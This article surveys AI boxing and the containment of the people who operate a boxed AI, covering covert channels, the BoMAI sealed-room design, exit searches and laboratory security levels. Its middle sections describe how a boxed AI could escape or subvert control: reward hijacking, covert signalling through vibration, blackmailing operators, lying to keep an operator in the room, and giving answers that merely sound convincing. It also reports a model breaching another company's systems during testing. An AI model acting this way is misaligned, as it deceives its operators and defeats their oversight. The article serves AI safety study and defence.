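# Containing the operators of a boxed AI: isolation, exit controls and quarantine for staff

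## What an AI box is, and where its operators stand

An AI box is a physical and digital enclosure meant to stop an artificial intelligence from affecting the world except through channels its keepers allow. Usually, the machine is imagined running in an isolated room with no network connection, while a person types questions to it and reads the replies. That person is an operator, someone who reads the boxed AI's output and gives it questions, data or rewards. A gatekeeper is someone who can let the AI, or its output, out of the box. One person may do both jobs. LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed the subject, lists two challenges for any box: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing its keepers to let it out.

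Most AI box designs confine the computer but let its operators go home in the evening. A smaller group of proposals also restricts the operators, who may be locked in during a session, searched when they leave, isolated for a period afterwards, or limited in what they can learn and repeat.

### Why anyone would box an AI

The case for a box starts with testing, because developers find out how a new system behaves by running it, and running a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives the example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system of roughly human ability across most mental tasks, trained to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and reach the largest score the game can store, 2³¹ − 1. An AI rewarded for its score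 would have reason to look for the same bugs, and then for bugs in the software that runs the game, because a computer outside the game might record an even higher score. It could end up running code on a server its developers never meant it to reach, even if no one had given it a hostile purpose.

In August 2026 Meta became the third major AI developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an article on a US congressman's website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), attributes the Meta breach to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, which let the model reach the internet. If that account is right, the barrier failed through a technical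 mistake, and controls on operators would have helped only if they also caught the mistake.

Few writers on the subject expect a box to hold a machine much more intelligent than its keepers. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat containment as a tool for testing and development until researchers can build systems that are safe without it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, study the Oracle AI, a boxed system that only answers questions, and find considerable challenges even in this narrow design. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, still makes a modest case for boxing. A well-designed enclosure closes off physical escape and leaves persuasion as the main route out, and developers can add further controls. People with opposed politics could also agree that a safe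 oracle stays in the box and answers accurately, but they would disagree about the values to give an AI that acts on its own. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, a survey of more than fifty containment ideas, makes boxing the third of four layers of defence and guesses that it might offer about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this difficulty, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, which give the customer evidence for a complaint, a leak will generally leave no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

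A channel is any route by which information crosses the boundary, intended or not. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. One of Lampson's examples of a channel is the bill, which the program's owner must see in order to collect payment. If the program can set the charge at either $10 or $11, it can use the charge to send its owner the answer to one yes-or-no question about the customer's data, which is one bit. If it can choose among 1,024 amounts, the bill can carry ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), enough to pick out one name from a list of a thousand. In general, a choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂ N bits. Lampson thought that a strict format could limit the bill to a few bits or tens of bits, and that reducing that to zero would take much more drastic measures.

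Other leaks on Lampson's list use things that nobody designed to carry messages. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A leaking program can hold a file open for reading to signal "one" and close it to signal "zero", while a second program tries to open the same file for writing and checks for an error. With two more files to keep time, the two programs can send a steady stream of data. A program can also vary the load it puts on the machine, so that an accomplice elsewhere on the system can read the message from the changes in speed. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the effect on the machine is greater than zero. Lampson sorts all these routes into storage that an outsider can later read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never intended for communication, such as the load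 on the system.

Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would prevent leaks, but Lampson dismisses it as impractical. He replaces it with a rule he calls transitivity: if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that second program must be confined too. Lampson was writing about software and did not apply the rule to people, but the same reasoning underlies every proposal to contain the operators of an AI box. Each time the AI displays an answer, it calls on a person to do something with it, so the keepers must either trust that person or confine them.

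Lampson's account of confining a program fits human operators imperfectly, for two reasons. First, he requires a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next, which he notes is easy to enforce on most systems, but no comparable procedure erases an operator's memory at the end of a shift. Second, he was worried about a secret reaching a recipient who was waiting for it, while the keepers of an AI also have to worry about a persuasive argument or a subtly flawed design, either of which can do damage without an accomplice outside.

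For customers who cannot afford to close every covert channel, Lampson suggests limiting how much the channels can carry. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* applies the same idea when it considers restricting an oracle to the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Three options carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per question. Letting the oracle give a probability to three figures instead raises the limit to roughly ten bits, although the operators may then need fewer follow-up questions. A cap on bits limits how elaborate a message can be, but not how much harm a short one can do, since a false "yes" to the question of whether a design is safe to build fits into a single bit.

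### Outside the boundary or inside it

The containment boundary is where the keepers block, check or delay everything that leaves. An operator can stand on either side of it.

When the operator is outside the box, anything they read on the screen has already left the box. Any check therefore has to happen before the words appear, through a filter, a delay or a very short list of permitted answers. Such checks are hard to make complete. Babcock and colleagues point out in their 2017 guidelines that an AI might hide messages in the images it produces or in the pattern of its power consumption, and that the action that releases it could look harmless, such as plugging something in.

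An operator inside the boundary can read the AI's output without releasing it to the outside world. For example, an operator might ask for the design of a water pump and receive forty pages. An operator outside the boundary could send the file to an engineer within a minute. One inside could study every page, and even become convinced that the pump must go into production at once, without affecting the outside world until they left or passed something out. The keepers can therefore allow a much fuller conversation than they would risk with an operator outside. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) bases a theoretical design called BoMAI on this arrangement, with each session ending when the operator leaves the sealed room.

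The check is still needed, but it now applies to the person instead of the text, and a person is much harder to inspect than a file. If the operator can open the door at will and carry the design out unexamined, the room does little more than delay the release.

### What the boxing literature asks of staff

The Oracle AI work places most of its controls on the machine. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a cage that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker, perhaps surrounded by explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. It assumes that developers will choose the least corruptible gatekeeper they can find, but warns against relying on that choice, because an advanced oracle could manipulate a decent person by offering to end poverty or disease. This worry has some informal support from a role-playing game in which people playing a boxed AI have often persuaded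 human gatekeepers to release them.

In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues treat this as a question of policy. Developers set rules about whom the AI may communicate with and through what medium, based on how intelligent they think it is, and the container enforces those rules. Babcock and colleagues argue that past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI, and that past a higher level, staff should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. They do not specify either level.

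Their 2017 guidelines briefly describe how staff might fail. High stakes cause stress, which leads to mistakes. An employee might release the system deliberately, for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. Only a very small number of people need to deal with the AI directly, so an employer can screen and train them thoroughly, but those few people also face all the trickery the AI is capable of. The guidelines say that nobody had yet explored countermeasures.

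The guidelines also sort containment measures by how much they burden the work. Light measures are about as convenient as ordinary software tools, medium ones add a modest burden, and heavy ones seriously hamper the work. Medium measures include stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and adding outside supervisors whom the laboratory tests with drills. Developers in a race would probably reject heavy measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. The guidelines do not classify confining staff, but it would surely count as heavy.

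Turchin gives the fullest list of staff precautions, under the heading of protection against social manipulation:

- No single person has the authority to let the AI out, and a group discusses any communication with it.
- A second controller supervises each operator, much as ground control supervises pilots.
- Delays in communication, and before operators act, leave time for second thoughts.
- The facility protects personal information about its operators.
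- A simple AI program watches the operators for changes in emotion, drowsiness, suspicious keywords and illegal access to data.
- Any attempt by the AI to manipulate someone into releasing it triggers an automatic response.
- Written codes govern everything the operators do.
- Operators take no unauthorised information carriers, such as disks, in or out.

Turchin draws on the example of aircraft cockpits, where pilots make several mistakes an hour and a second pilot catches them. But pilots' mistakes are mostly accidents, whereas a boxed AI might try to lead both operators into the same mistake. He raises a similar doubt about layered defences in general, since a powerful enough agent may get through every layer. He also cites Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who took classified files, as a failure of staff monitoring at high-security institutions. Only the last item on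 his list covers operators as they leave, and its example is a disk, so an operator could comply fully and still leave with a memorised paragraph.

### Four controls, and which of them exist

To put operators inside the boundary, the keepers need some combination of four controls: sealing people in with the AI during a session, searching them when they leave, limiting what they know and may repeat, and holding them afterwards. They can hold a person in quarantine, which means keeping them apart after contact to see whether harm appears, or in lock-in, which lasts until what the person knows no longer needs to be secret.

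AI companies already limit what their staff know. In *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, McKay relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has fingerprint scanners at its offices and uses "information tenting", a policy restricting which employees may see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared spaces. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Nolan also reports that a federal review scheme would hold new models in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's staff.

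In September 2026 an OpenAI team that sweeps rooms for surveillance equipment found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference-room television, and the company traced it to an employee, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Searches of AI staff themselves appear as a benchmark in a RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. The study sets out five levels of protection for the technical know-how in researchers' heads and files, and suggests that most leading developers may already meet the lower levels. Level four adds exit screening, which can include inspecting bags and clothing, and level five adds travel restrictions and possible living quarters on site. The study describes what each level would take but does not recommend that anyone adopt it.

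All of these measures, whether in use or only proposed, protect secrets or restrict access to powerful models. None is meant to stop an AI from reaching the outside world through the people who talk to it. This difference affects their design because an operator, unlike a spy, may leave with a boxed AI's message in mind without knowing that it is one.

The sealed room exists only as a design, for an algorithm that Cohen and colleagues themselves call "not remotely tractable". Holding operators after a session is even less developed in AI work. Neither Turchin's list nor the human-factors part of the 2017 guidelines includes it, and the nearest provision in the RAND benchmarks is a cooling-off period for some staff who move from one secret project to another. Laboratories do not publish all their security measures, so private practice may go further. The publicly documented working examples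 come from places that confine people for other reasons, such as quarantine laboratories and examination centres.

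## The sealed room that locks the operator in with the AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a design that seals the operator in with the AI for each session. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter presented the design at an AI conference in 2020 and extended it in their 2021 journal paper. Unlike most boxes, which are meant to hold an AI that may have reasons to get out, BoMAI is meant to remove those reasons, partly by locking the door.

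BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical reward. Designers hope that such a system can earn reward only by doing its task well, but a capable enough learner could earn more by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and disabling anyone who might interfere. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking and regard it as the correct way to maximise reward, not a malfunction. It is one case of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power because power makes most goals easier to reach. They offer BoMAI as an exception to this thesis.

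### One session, step by step

An episode, or session, has a fixed number of steps. At each step the AI puts a text of limited length on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply of limited length and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The AI chooses its texts to maximize the total reward for the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes. It is called "myopic" for this reason.

The room has one door, and no information may leave while it is shut. The operator presses a button to get out. Before the door opens, the computer finishes the episode by recording an empty message and a reward of zero for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, and the door then locks again. Each episode also has a time limit. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs an operating system that its builders have checked by mathematical proof.

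Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the operator presses the button after giving full marks for the first 60. The AI's total is then fixed at 60, whatever the operator does in the corridor.

The operator is in the room to score the AI's work. Cohen and colleagues say that a human in the loop is "not a safety measure" in this design. Some tasks, such as constructing a good argument or proposing a research agenda, have no automatic test, so a person has to judge the result. For simpler tasks, a program could do the scoring and the room could be empty. The scoring has to happen inside the boundary because an operator in an ordinary office would be part of the outside world, where the AI's earlier messages might already have had effects.

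A second person, the mentor, helps the AI to learn. In some episodes the mentor chooses the AI's actions and the AI observes the results. The chance of such an episode rises with the amount the AI expects to learn from it, and falls towards zero as the AI runs out of things to learn. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post about the design, explains that the AI does not explore by itself because a purely curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that earned reward. Cohen and his co-authors prove that, with a mentor, the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but have not proved this.

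### Why power outside the room is useless to the AI

The argument for the room is that nothing that happens outside it can raise the AI's total reward for the episode. The AI selects its messages only for the reward they bring in that episode. Those messages can change the outside world only through the operator, after the operator has left. By then the computer has already recorded every reward for the episode.

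Cohen and colleagues draw this as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, a path runs from the AI's action out into the world and back to its reward. In BoMAI's diagram, the room and the world affect each other only between episodes, so any effect the AI has on the world comes back too late to change the current episode's reward.

Suppose that at step 60 the AI could write a message that would send the operator out to build a machine giving the AI permanent control of the reward keyboard. An ordinary learner could gain more from that message than from any honest answer, but BoMAI would lose up to 40 points by sending it and gain nothing.

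The argument depends on both the closed door and the short horizon. If the door were open, people outside could act on the AI's messages and come back to raise its reward before the episode ended. If the AI cared about later episodes, it might accept zero reward for the rest of this one in exchange for full reward in those. Even with both conditions in place, the AI can still gain from power inside the room, so it has a reason to manipulate the operator into giving it higher reward.

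### What the AI must learn to believe

The argument so far is about the room itself, but an AI plans according to what it expects, and BoMAI's expectations are not correct at first. It starts with a vast collection of world-models, which are programs that use the record so far to predict the operator's next reply and reward. Each model has a starting weight, called its prior, and gains weight if it predicts well. At the start of every episode, BoMAI plans with the model that has the most weight.

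Two of these models can fit everything the AI has observed equally well and still lead to very different plans. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one model defines the reward as the number the operator enters, and the other defines it as the number stored in a certain cell of the computer's memory. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two numbers match, so the AI cannot learn from ordinary experience which model is right.

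An AI that planned with the memory-cell model would have a reason to influence the outside world. It might trick the operator into starting some process, once they had left, that eventually replaced the zeros recorded when the door opened with the maximum value. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties does not guarantee that an agent placed in that situation will behave well.

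Experience cannot distinguish the two models, so the design has to do so through their starting weights. The first version of the design also relied on an antechamber that would give departing operators amnesia. The published versions drop the antechamber and penalise world-models for the memory they use during an episode.

Each world-model runs on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. BoMAI's version has two working tapes. One has a limited number of cells, ℓ, and is available during an episode. The other has no limit, but the machine can use it only between episodes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is shut can track the room on the short tape and bring the rest of the world up to date afterwards. A model in which outside events determine the current reward must work out those events before it can report the reward,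 so it has to fit them on the short tape as well. The starting weight w of a model shrinks as its short tape grows:

w ∝ β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have. If β is 0.1, it starts with one ten-billionth. A model that predicts better than its rivals can overcome this handicap as evidence comes in. When two models always predict the same thing, the handicap remains, which should keep the memory-cell model from outweighing its rival.

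A Turing machine can also store information in its internal states, so a model might use them to get around a limit on tape. In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues therefore measure memory as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states. Doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding one cell.

### The theorem and its main assumption

The penalty works only if the dangerous models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the real world does. The rationale is that simulating the room and the changing world together takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

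The AI's favoured model eventually predicts the results of the AI's actual behaviour accurately. If β is small enough, it also eventually uses no more memory than the true model, with high probability. Given the assumption above, a dangerous model cannot meet both conditions, because an accurate one would need too much memory. So after some episode, the favoured model is benign and stays benign. The Eventual Benignity theorem states that the probability of reaching such an episode approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

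For any particular β the probability may be less than 1, and lowering β also reduces the starting weight of accurate models that need a lot of memory, so the AI may take longer to adopt them. The proof further assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. This assumption is standard in computer science but awkward here, because the penalty is meant to discourage plans to tamper with the computer.

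The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, for which programmers had posted solutions on a public leaderboard. From the neural networks that did better than the median on each task, they picked the one whose widest layer was smallest. They used the width of that layer as a measure of memory and compared it with the number of variables describing the task. The widths generally rise with the number of variables, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, and one with two variables needed 20. The width of a network that plays a small game is also only a rough guide to the memory needed to model a person in a sealed room. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter,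 and they suggest a better test, which is to check whether modelling one environment takes less memory than modelling a larger environment that contains it.

The assumption might fail because operators think about what will happen after they leave, as David Krueger pointed out in a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. An AI that predicts its operator closely may have to reproduce some of those thoughts, and it could then reuse them to simulate the outside world with little extra computation. Cohen replied that an operator would not imagine everything a model needs to know about the outside, so the simulation would still take some extra computation. They were discussing an earlier version that penalised computing time, but the same question arises for memory.

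### Before the limit

The theorem does not identify the episode after which the AI is safe, and it puts no bound on what might happen before then. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, asked Cohen for such a bound, but added that it might be of only academic interest if a single bad episode could end in disaster.

Dai also described a model that might cause trouble in the meantime, a short program that simulates a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could predict the operator accurately for a long time, until BoMAI relied on their predictions, and then give false ones to steer its actions. Another participant replied that the theorem allows for this. Each false prediction reduces the model's weight, so the interference must eventually stop, but it can happen any finite number of times before then. Cohen argued that a model running such a simulation would be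 slower than one that simply predicted well. His reply depended on the earlier penalty for computing time, while the published design relies on the Space Requirements Assumption to exclude such models.

Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for the period before the limit. The AI should soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and its keepers can teach it this repeatedly during the episodes in which the mentor chooses its actions. Because the AI never sees the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This makes it plausible that the AI would not make crude plans to get the operator outside. The argument does less to rule out the memory-tampering plan, because a model that equates reward with a memory cell also predicts zeros whenever the door opens early, so the lesson would not count against that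 model.

In the forum post, Cohen says he suspects the agent would be unambitious for its whole lifetime, but that the title includes "asymptotically" because he has proved only the asymptotic result.

### A glass room inside two vacuums

The causal argument needs a room that information cannot leave, and an appendix to the paper describes how to build one. Cohen and colleagues call the design elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and an outer concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. Airtight doors lead through each layer.

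The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot take the machine apart. Instead of using a keyboard, the operator types messages and rewards by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass box. If sensors detect a rise in pressure in either near-vacuum, which would suggest that something has broken through, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the risk to the operator much smaller than that of coal mining or space flight, but they give no figures.

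They make three assumptions:

- Information can cross space only through waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control any particles with mass that their body gives off and that pass through glass.

From these they argue that builders could prevent the operator from sending more than X bits to the outside during an episode. They do not specify X. Vibration is the hardest route to close, because something solid has to hold the glass box up unless the whole installation is in orbit. An operator could stamp or tap a code through the support.

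In their solution, the builders have to deal only with a middle range of frequencies, because very slow vibrations cannot carry much information before the episode ends and a human operator does not have the energy to produce very fast ones. The inner part of the support would dampen the vibrations in that range, perhaps as noise-cancelling headphones do, and the outer part would add random noise to drown out whatever remained.

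Under a standard formula from information theory, a channel with a frequency range of B hertz, signal power S and random noise of power N can carry at most B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. If the range is 1,000 hertz and the noise is a million times stronger than the signal, the limit is about 0.0014 bits per second, or roughly five bits an hour. More noise would lower the limit further but never to zero, so this method, like Lampson's suggestion for computer programs, limits the leak but can't completely remove it.

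The appendix covers other routes for signals more briefly. A person could in principle signal by moving about in the path of neutrinos, but these particles pass through almost everything, and a typical person stops only one every few years. Muons are easier to detect, but lead in the outer wall could block them. Gravitational waves from a moving body are far too weak for any known detector.

In the forum discussion, a commenter asked about the power supply, cooling and air supply. Cohen answered that the power supply could sit in the inner wall with the computer, that builders could cap the computer's power draw, and that the operator could have an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice on the floor. Relying on a tank and ice would presumably limit how long a session could last.

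### Channels that nobody knows about

The same commenter doubted that any such room could hold a superintelligent AI. A proof that a signal cannot get out is only as reliable as the physics behind it, and the AI may understand physics better than the builders do. An unknown channel also doesn't need a listener at the other end, since it might move matter directly or feed into some other channel.

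Cohen accepted that the proof would depend on a model of physics, but he thought it extremely likely that a person or computer working alone with limited energy could not send information by any route outside his list. If scientists discovered another route, the keepers would shut BoMAI down or redesign the room.

That would deal with channels that people find before the AI does, but the commenter was mainly worried about those the AI finds first. BoMAI's design still offers some protection that an ordinary box lacks. The AI has no motive to use an outward leak unless the effects can come back and raise its reward before the episode ends. An unknown channel would therefore have to work in both directions, or bring someone or something into the room, within the time limit. A superintelligent AI might manage this, but it would be harder than getting a message out.

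### Whether an AI with no reason to leave needs a box

The commenter also argued that the box need not be secure if the AI does not want to get out, and that the AI need not be safe if it cannot get out, although it will not be very useful. On this view, BoMAI does not want to leave, so the room's glass and concrete are unnecessary.

Cohen replied that he did consider BoMAI truly boxed. Elsewhere in the discussion, he rejected the idea that the design is safe mainly because the AI would find it easier to manipulate the operator than to escape. He wrote that the safety comes from the AI's lack of goals in the outside world, and that it lacks them "if and only if the box is secure". The same algorithm on a computer in an open office would have reason to seize control of its rewards. The walls remove the AI's motive to leave, but only while they keep outside power from helping it. This answers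 the dilemma, but it also means that the walls and the lack of motive are not independent safeguards. If the room leaked in a way that let outside events affect the current reward, the AI would gain the means and the motive to use the leak at the same time.

Later work keeps the short horizon but does without the sealed room. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) train an AI to pursue only the immediate reward for each step. To make the AI useful on longer tasks, an overseer adds a score for how promising each step looks for the future. An AI trained this way has little reason to set up a trick that would raise its reward only several steps later. BoMAI can plan across a whole episode, and it depends on the room to cut off everything beyond that episode. *MONA* addresses AIs that learn to game their rewards, and it does not restrict where the overseers go.

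### Blackmail

An AI that is indifferent to the outside world might be willing to damage it. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem themselves and call it more serious than the risk of wrong answers. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. Once it had the rewards, it would have no incentive to call off the threat, because it does not care what happens after the episode.

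They give two reasons for thinking this is not extremely dangerous. The AI can affect the outside world only by making the operator its agent, so the operator can defeat a threat by going home and doing nothing. They also think an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat the AI could make.

The first reason is strong when the threat is open and the operator stays calm. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might unknowingly act as the AI's agent. If the harm is hidden in a design the operator has already accepted, doing nothing means throwing away the design and anything else from the session that might contain the same trap. The facility would then gain nothing from the episode. The operator would also have to keep to that decision after leaving, when confinement can no longer enforce it.

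### The operator who needs a doctor

The rule that cuts the AI off from the outside world also gives it a reason to keep the operator in the room. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks the AI whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, an honest AI loses its reward for the rest of the episode, because the operator will leave. In a 100-step episode, an AI that answers truthfully at step 10 could lose 90 points, so it would say no.

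Dai offered this as a counterexample to the claim that BoMAI would go on doing whatever task its operators wanted. Cohen conceded that the claim was "a bit sloppy". The AI can only learn tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room. For a hard question, this means it can learn to give an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not to give the true one.

Dai later suggested a partial remedy, in which the operator enters a single reward for the whole episode at any time. Cohen agreed that this was possible and that entering the reward could end the episode. The AI would then lose nothing by letting the operator leave early, provided the operator entered the reward first. An operator who fled in alarm would probably not stop to do that, so the AI could still lose its reward by telling them a frightening truth. Both published versions keep a reward at every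 step.

### Answers that convince

A milder version of the same problem affects almost every question the operator might ask. The operator has to mark each answer before leaving the room, so no one can test it outside first. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, made the same criticism in the forum discussion. He added that people who relied on such a system would soon fall behind others whose AI advisers gave answers that were actually good.

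Cohen and colleagues think that operators can make progress by trial and error, because a deceptive answer from an unambitious AI is not a catastrophe. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can enter the room to judge the next one, then use the following episode to ask for the best argument against that proposal. Dai objected that this argument would also be written to sound good. The team would then need a reply to it, and a reply to the reply, until they were searching an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand.

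The journal version describes two variants that might do better. In one, two AIs in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the operator picks the winner. Both AIs lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither gains by sending the operator out to rig the result. Cohen and colleagues hope that false arguments will be harder to sustain against an equally intelligent opponent.

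The other variant rewards the AI for making its operator better at prediction. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability, p, that it will happen. The AI's score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. With natural logarithms, if the event happens, the AI scores about −0.11 when the operator entered 90 per cent and −0.69 when the operator entered 50 per cent. The score depends on information from outside the room, which would seem to give the AI a reason to interfere with the outside world. To avoid this, the designers have the AI predict the record of outcomes on the assumption that its actions cannot influence it.

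### The open exit

When the operator blocks the exit laser, the system disarms the explosives, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors. Neither published version provides for searching, questioning or temporarily holding the operator. The cap of X bits applies only while the doors are shut, so an operator who could not have tapped out a single word through the support can walk out a minute later having memorized pages of information.

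The design deliberately lets a session affect the outside world. Cohen wrote that "these side effects are the only reason it's useful". He argued that they are acceptable because the AI has no motive to shape them, and that surprising outcomes should be expected only when something is working to bring them about.

An AI can, however, give bad advice without a motive. Another commenter gave the example of an AI that recommends wind farms. The plan looks good to the operator in the room, but the turbines kill birds and pests multiply. An adviser that stayed in contact could correct the plan as reports came in, but by then BoMAI's episode has ended and its score is final.

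Keepers could add their own controls beyond the door without undermining the causal argument, as long as those controls never change the AI's score. They could use what they discover at the exit to hold back the operator or the answer. But if a panel questioned an operator on the way out, decided the operator had been too generous and lowered the marks for the session, the AI's reward would depend on what happened after the door opened, and the AI would have a reason to influence the panel.

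## What a search at the exit can and cannot stop

A guard at the door is an obvious addition to BoMAI's sealed room. Government agencies and their contractors already search people who leave secret workplaces, and their rules show what guards can realistically look for.

### Devices, papers and bags

Exit screening starts at the entrance, because people who can't bring in a phone or memory stick can't carry out a copy on one. At the fourth of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out for RAND, staff leave phones, laptops, wearables and USB drives in secure storage outside the research area and may take in only equipment that the company manages. When staff leave, guards look for drives, printouts and photographs, and may send people through a detector.

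US rules for rooms that hold intelligence material rely more on the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts those rules for AI laboratories. The draft calls for walls, floor and ceiling that form an unbroken barrier, with soundproofing and radio shielding. It bans wireless devices and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Everyone passes through a vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. The vestibule stops one person from slipping through behind another, but it does not detect what anyone is carrying.

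The US rule for private contractors deals with that more directly. eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* requires a company that stores classified material to have a system to deter and detect people who bring such material in or take it out without permission. The company posts notices at entrances and exits warning that guards may inspect people's belongings. It limits inspections to areas where classified work is done, decides how often to inspect, and may choose people at random. Someone with a legitimate reason to take papers out gets an authorisation and leaves through a designated exit.

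Record-keeping backs up the guards. The company numbers each Top Secret item, issues a receipt whenever one changes hands, and counts them all once a year. Couriers list what they are carrying before they set out and check the list when they return. If a numbered document disappears, the annual count should reveal the loss even if the guards missed it, though possibly not for months. The count will not reveal that someone has photographed or read a document.

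### How often guards need to search

Random inspection works well against people who steal repeatedly. Suppose guards search one person in twenty and always find what that person is carrying. They have a 5 per cent chance of catching someone who takes papers home once, and about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching someone who does it on fifty evenings.

Searching a small share of people at the exit can still deter spies, because they often need many trips to build up a useful collection. With a boxed AI, however, one message may be enough to cause the harm. Its keepers would have to search every operator after every session, which adds to staff costs, and the search would have to work the first time.

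### Where searches come in RAND's levels

RAND first drew up its levels to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* matched five levels of protection to five classes of attacker. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept those classes and added measures to protect researchers' ideas. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures that affect what staff can take away.

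| Level | Attack it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Disk encryption, stronger login checks |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and off laptops; set procedures for departing employees |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | No removable storage; clear desks; spot checks on staff |
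| 4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Personal devices left outside; searches at the exit |
| 5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work; no talk about protected ideas outside approved areas |

Exit searches first appear at the level meant for state intelligence services. A laboratory that treated its operators as an ordinary insider risk could stop at level three, where staff face spot checks but no routine screening as they leave.

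Thiergart and colleagues, who are working towards level five, describe an AI that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They say that defences against it overlap substantially with defences against hostile states, and they leave measures specific to such an AI for later versions. The overlap is plausible when the AI tries to get its weights out of the building, since a foreign spy would want the same file. It is much weaker when the AI works by influencing an operator's beliefs, because that operator may be carrying nothing a spy would want.

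### What AI laboratories are known to do

Little is public about whether any AI laboratory searches its staff as they leave. The SL5 draft's acknowledgements list the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic as contributors, but this does not mean that either company has adopted the draft.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects them to move to storing weights only in data centres. Until they do, a member of staff could carry a model past a guard on a computer they have permission to take home.

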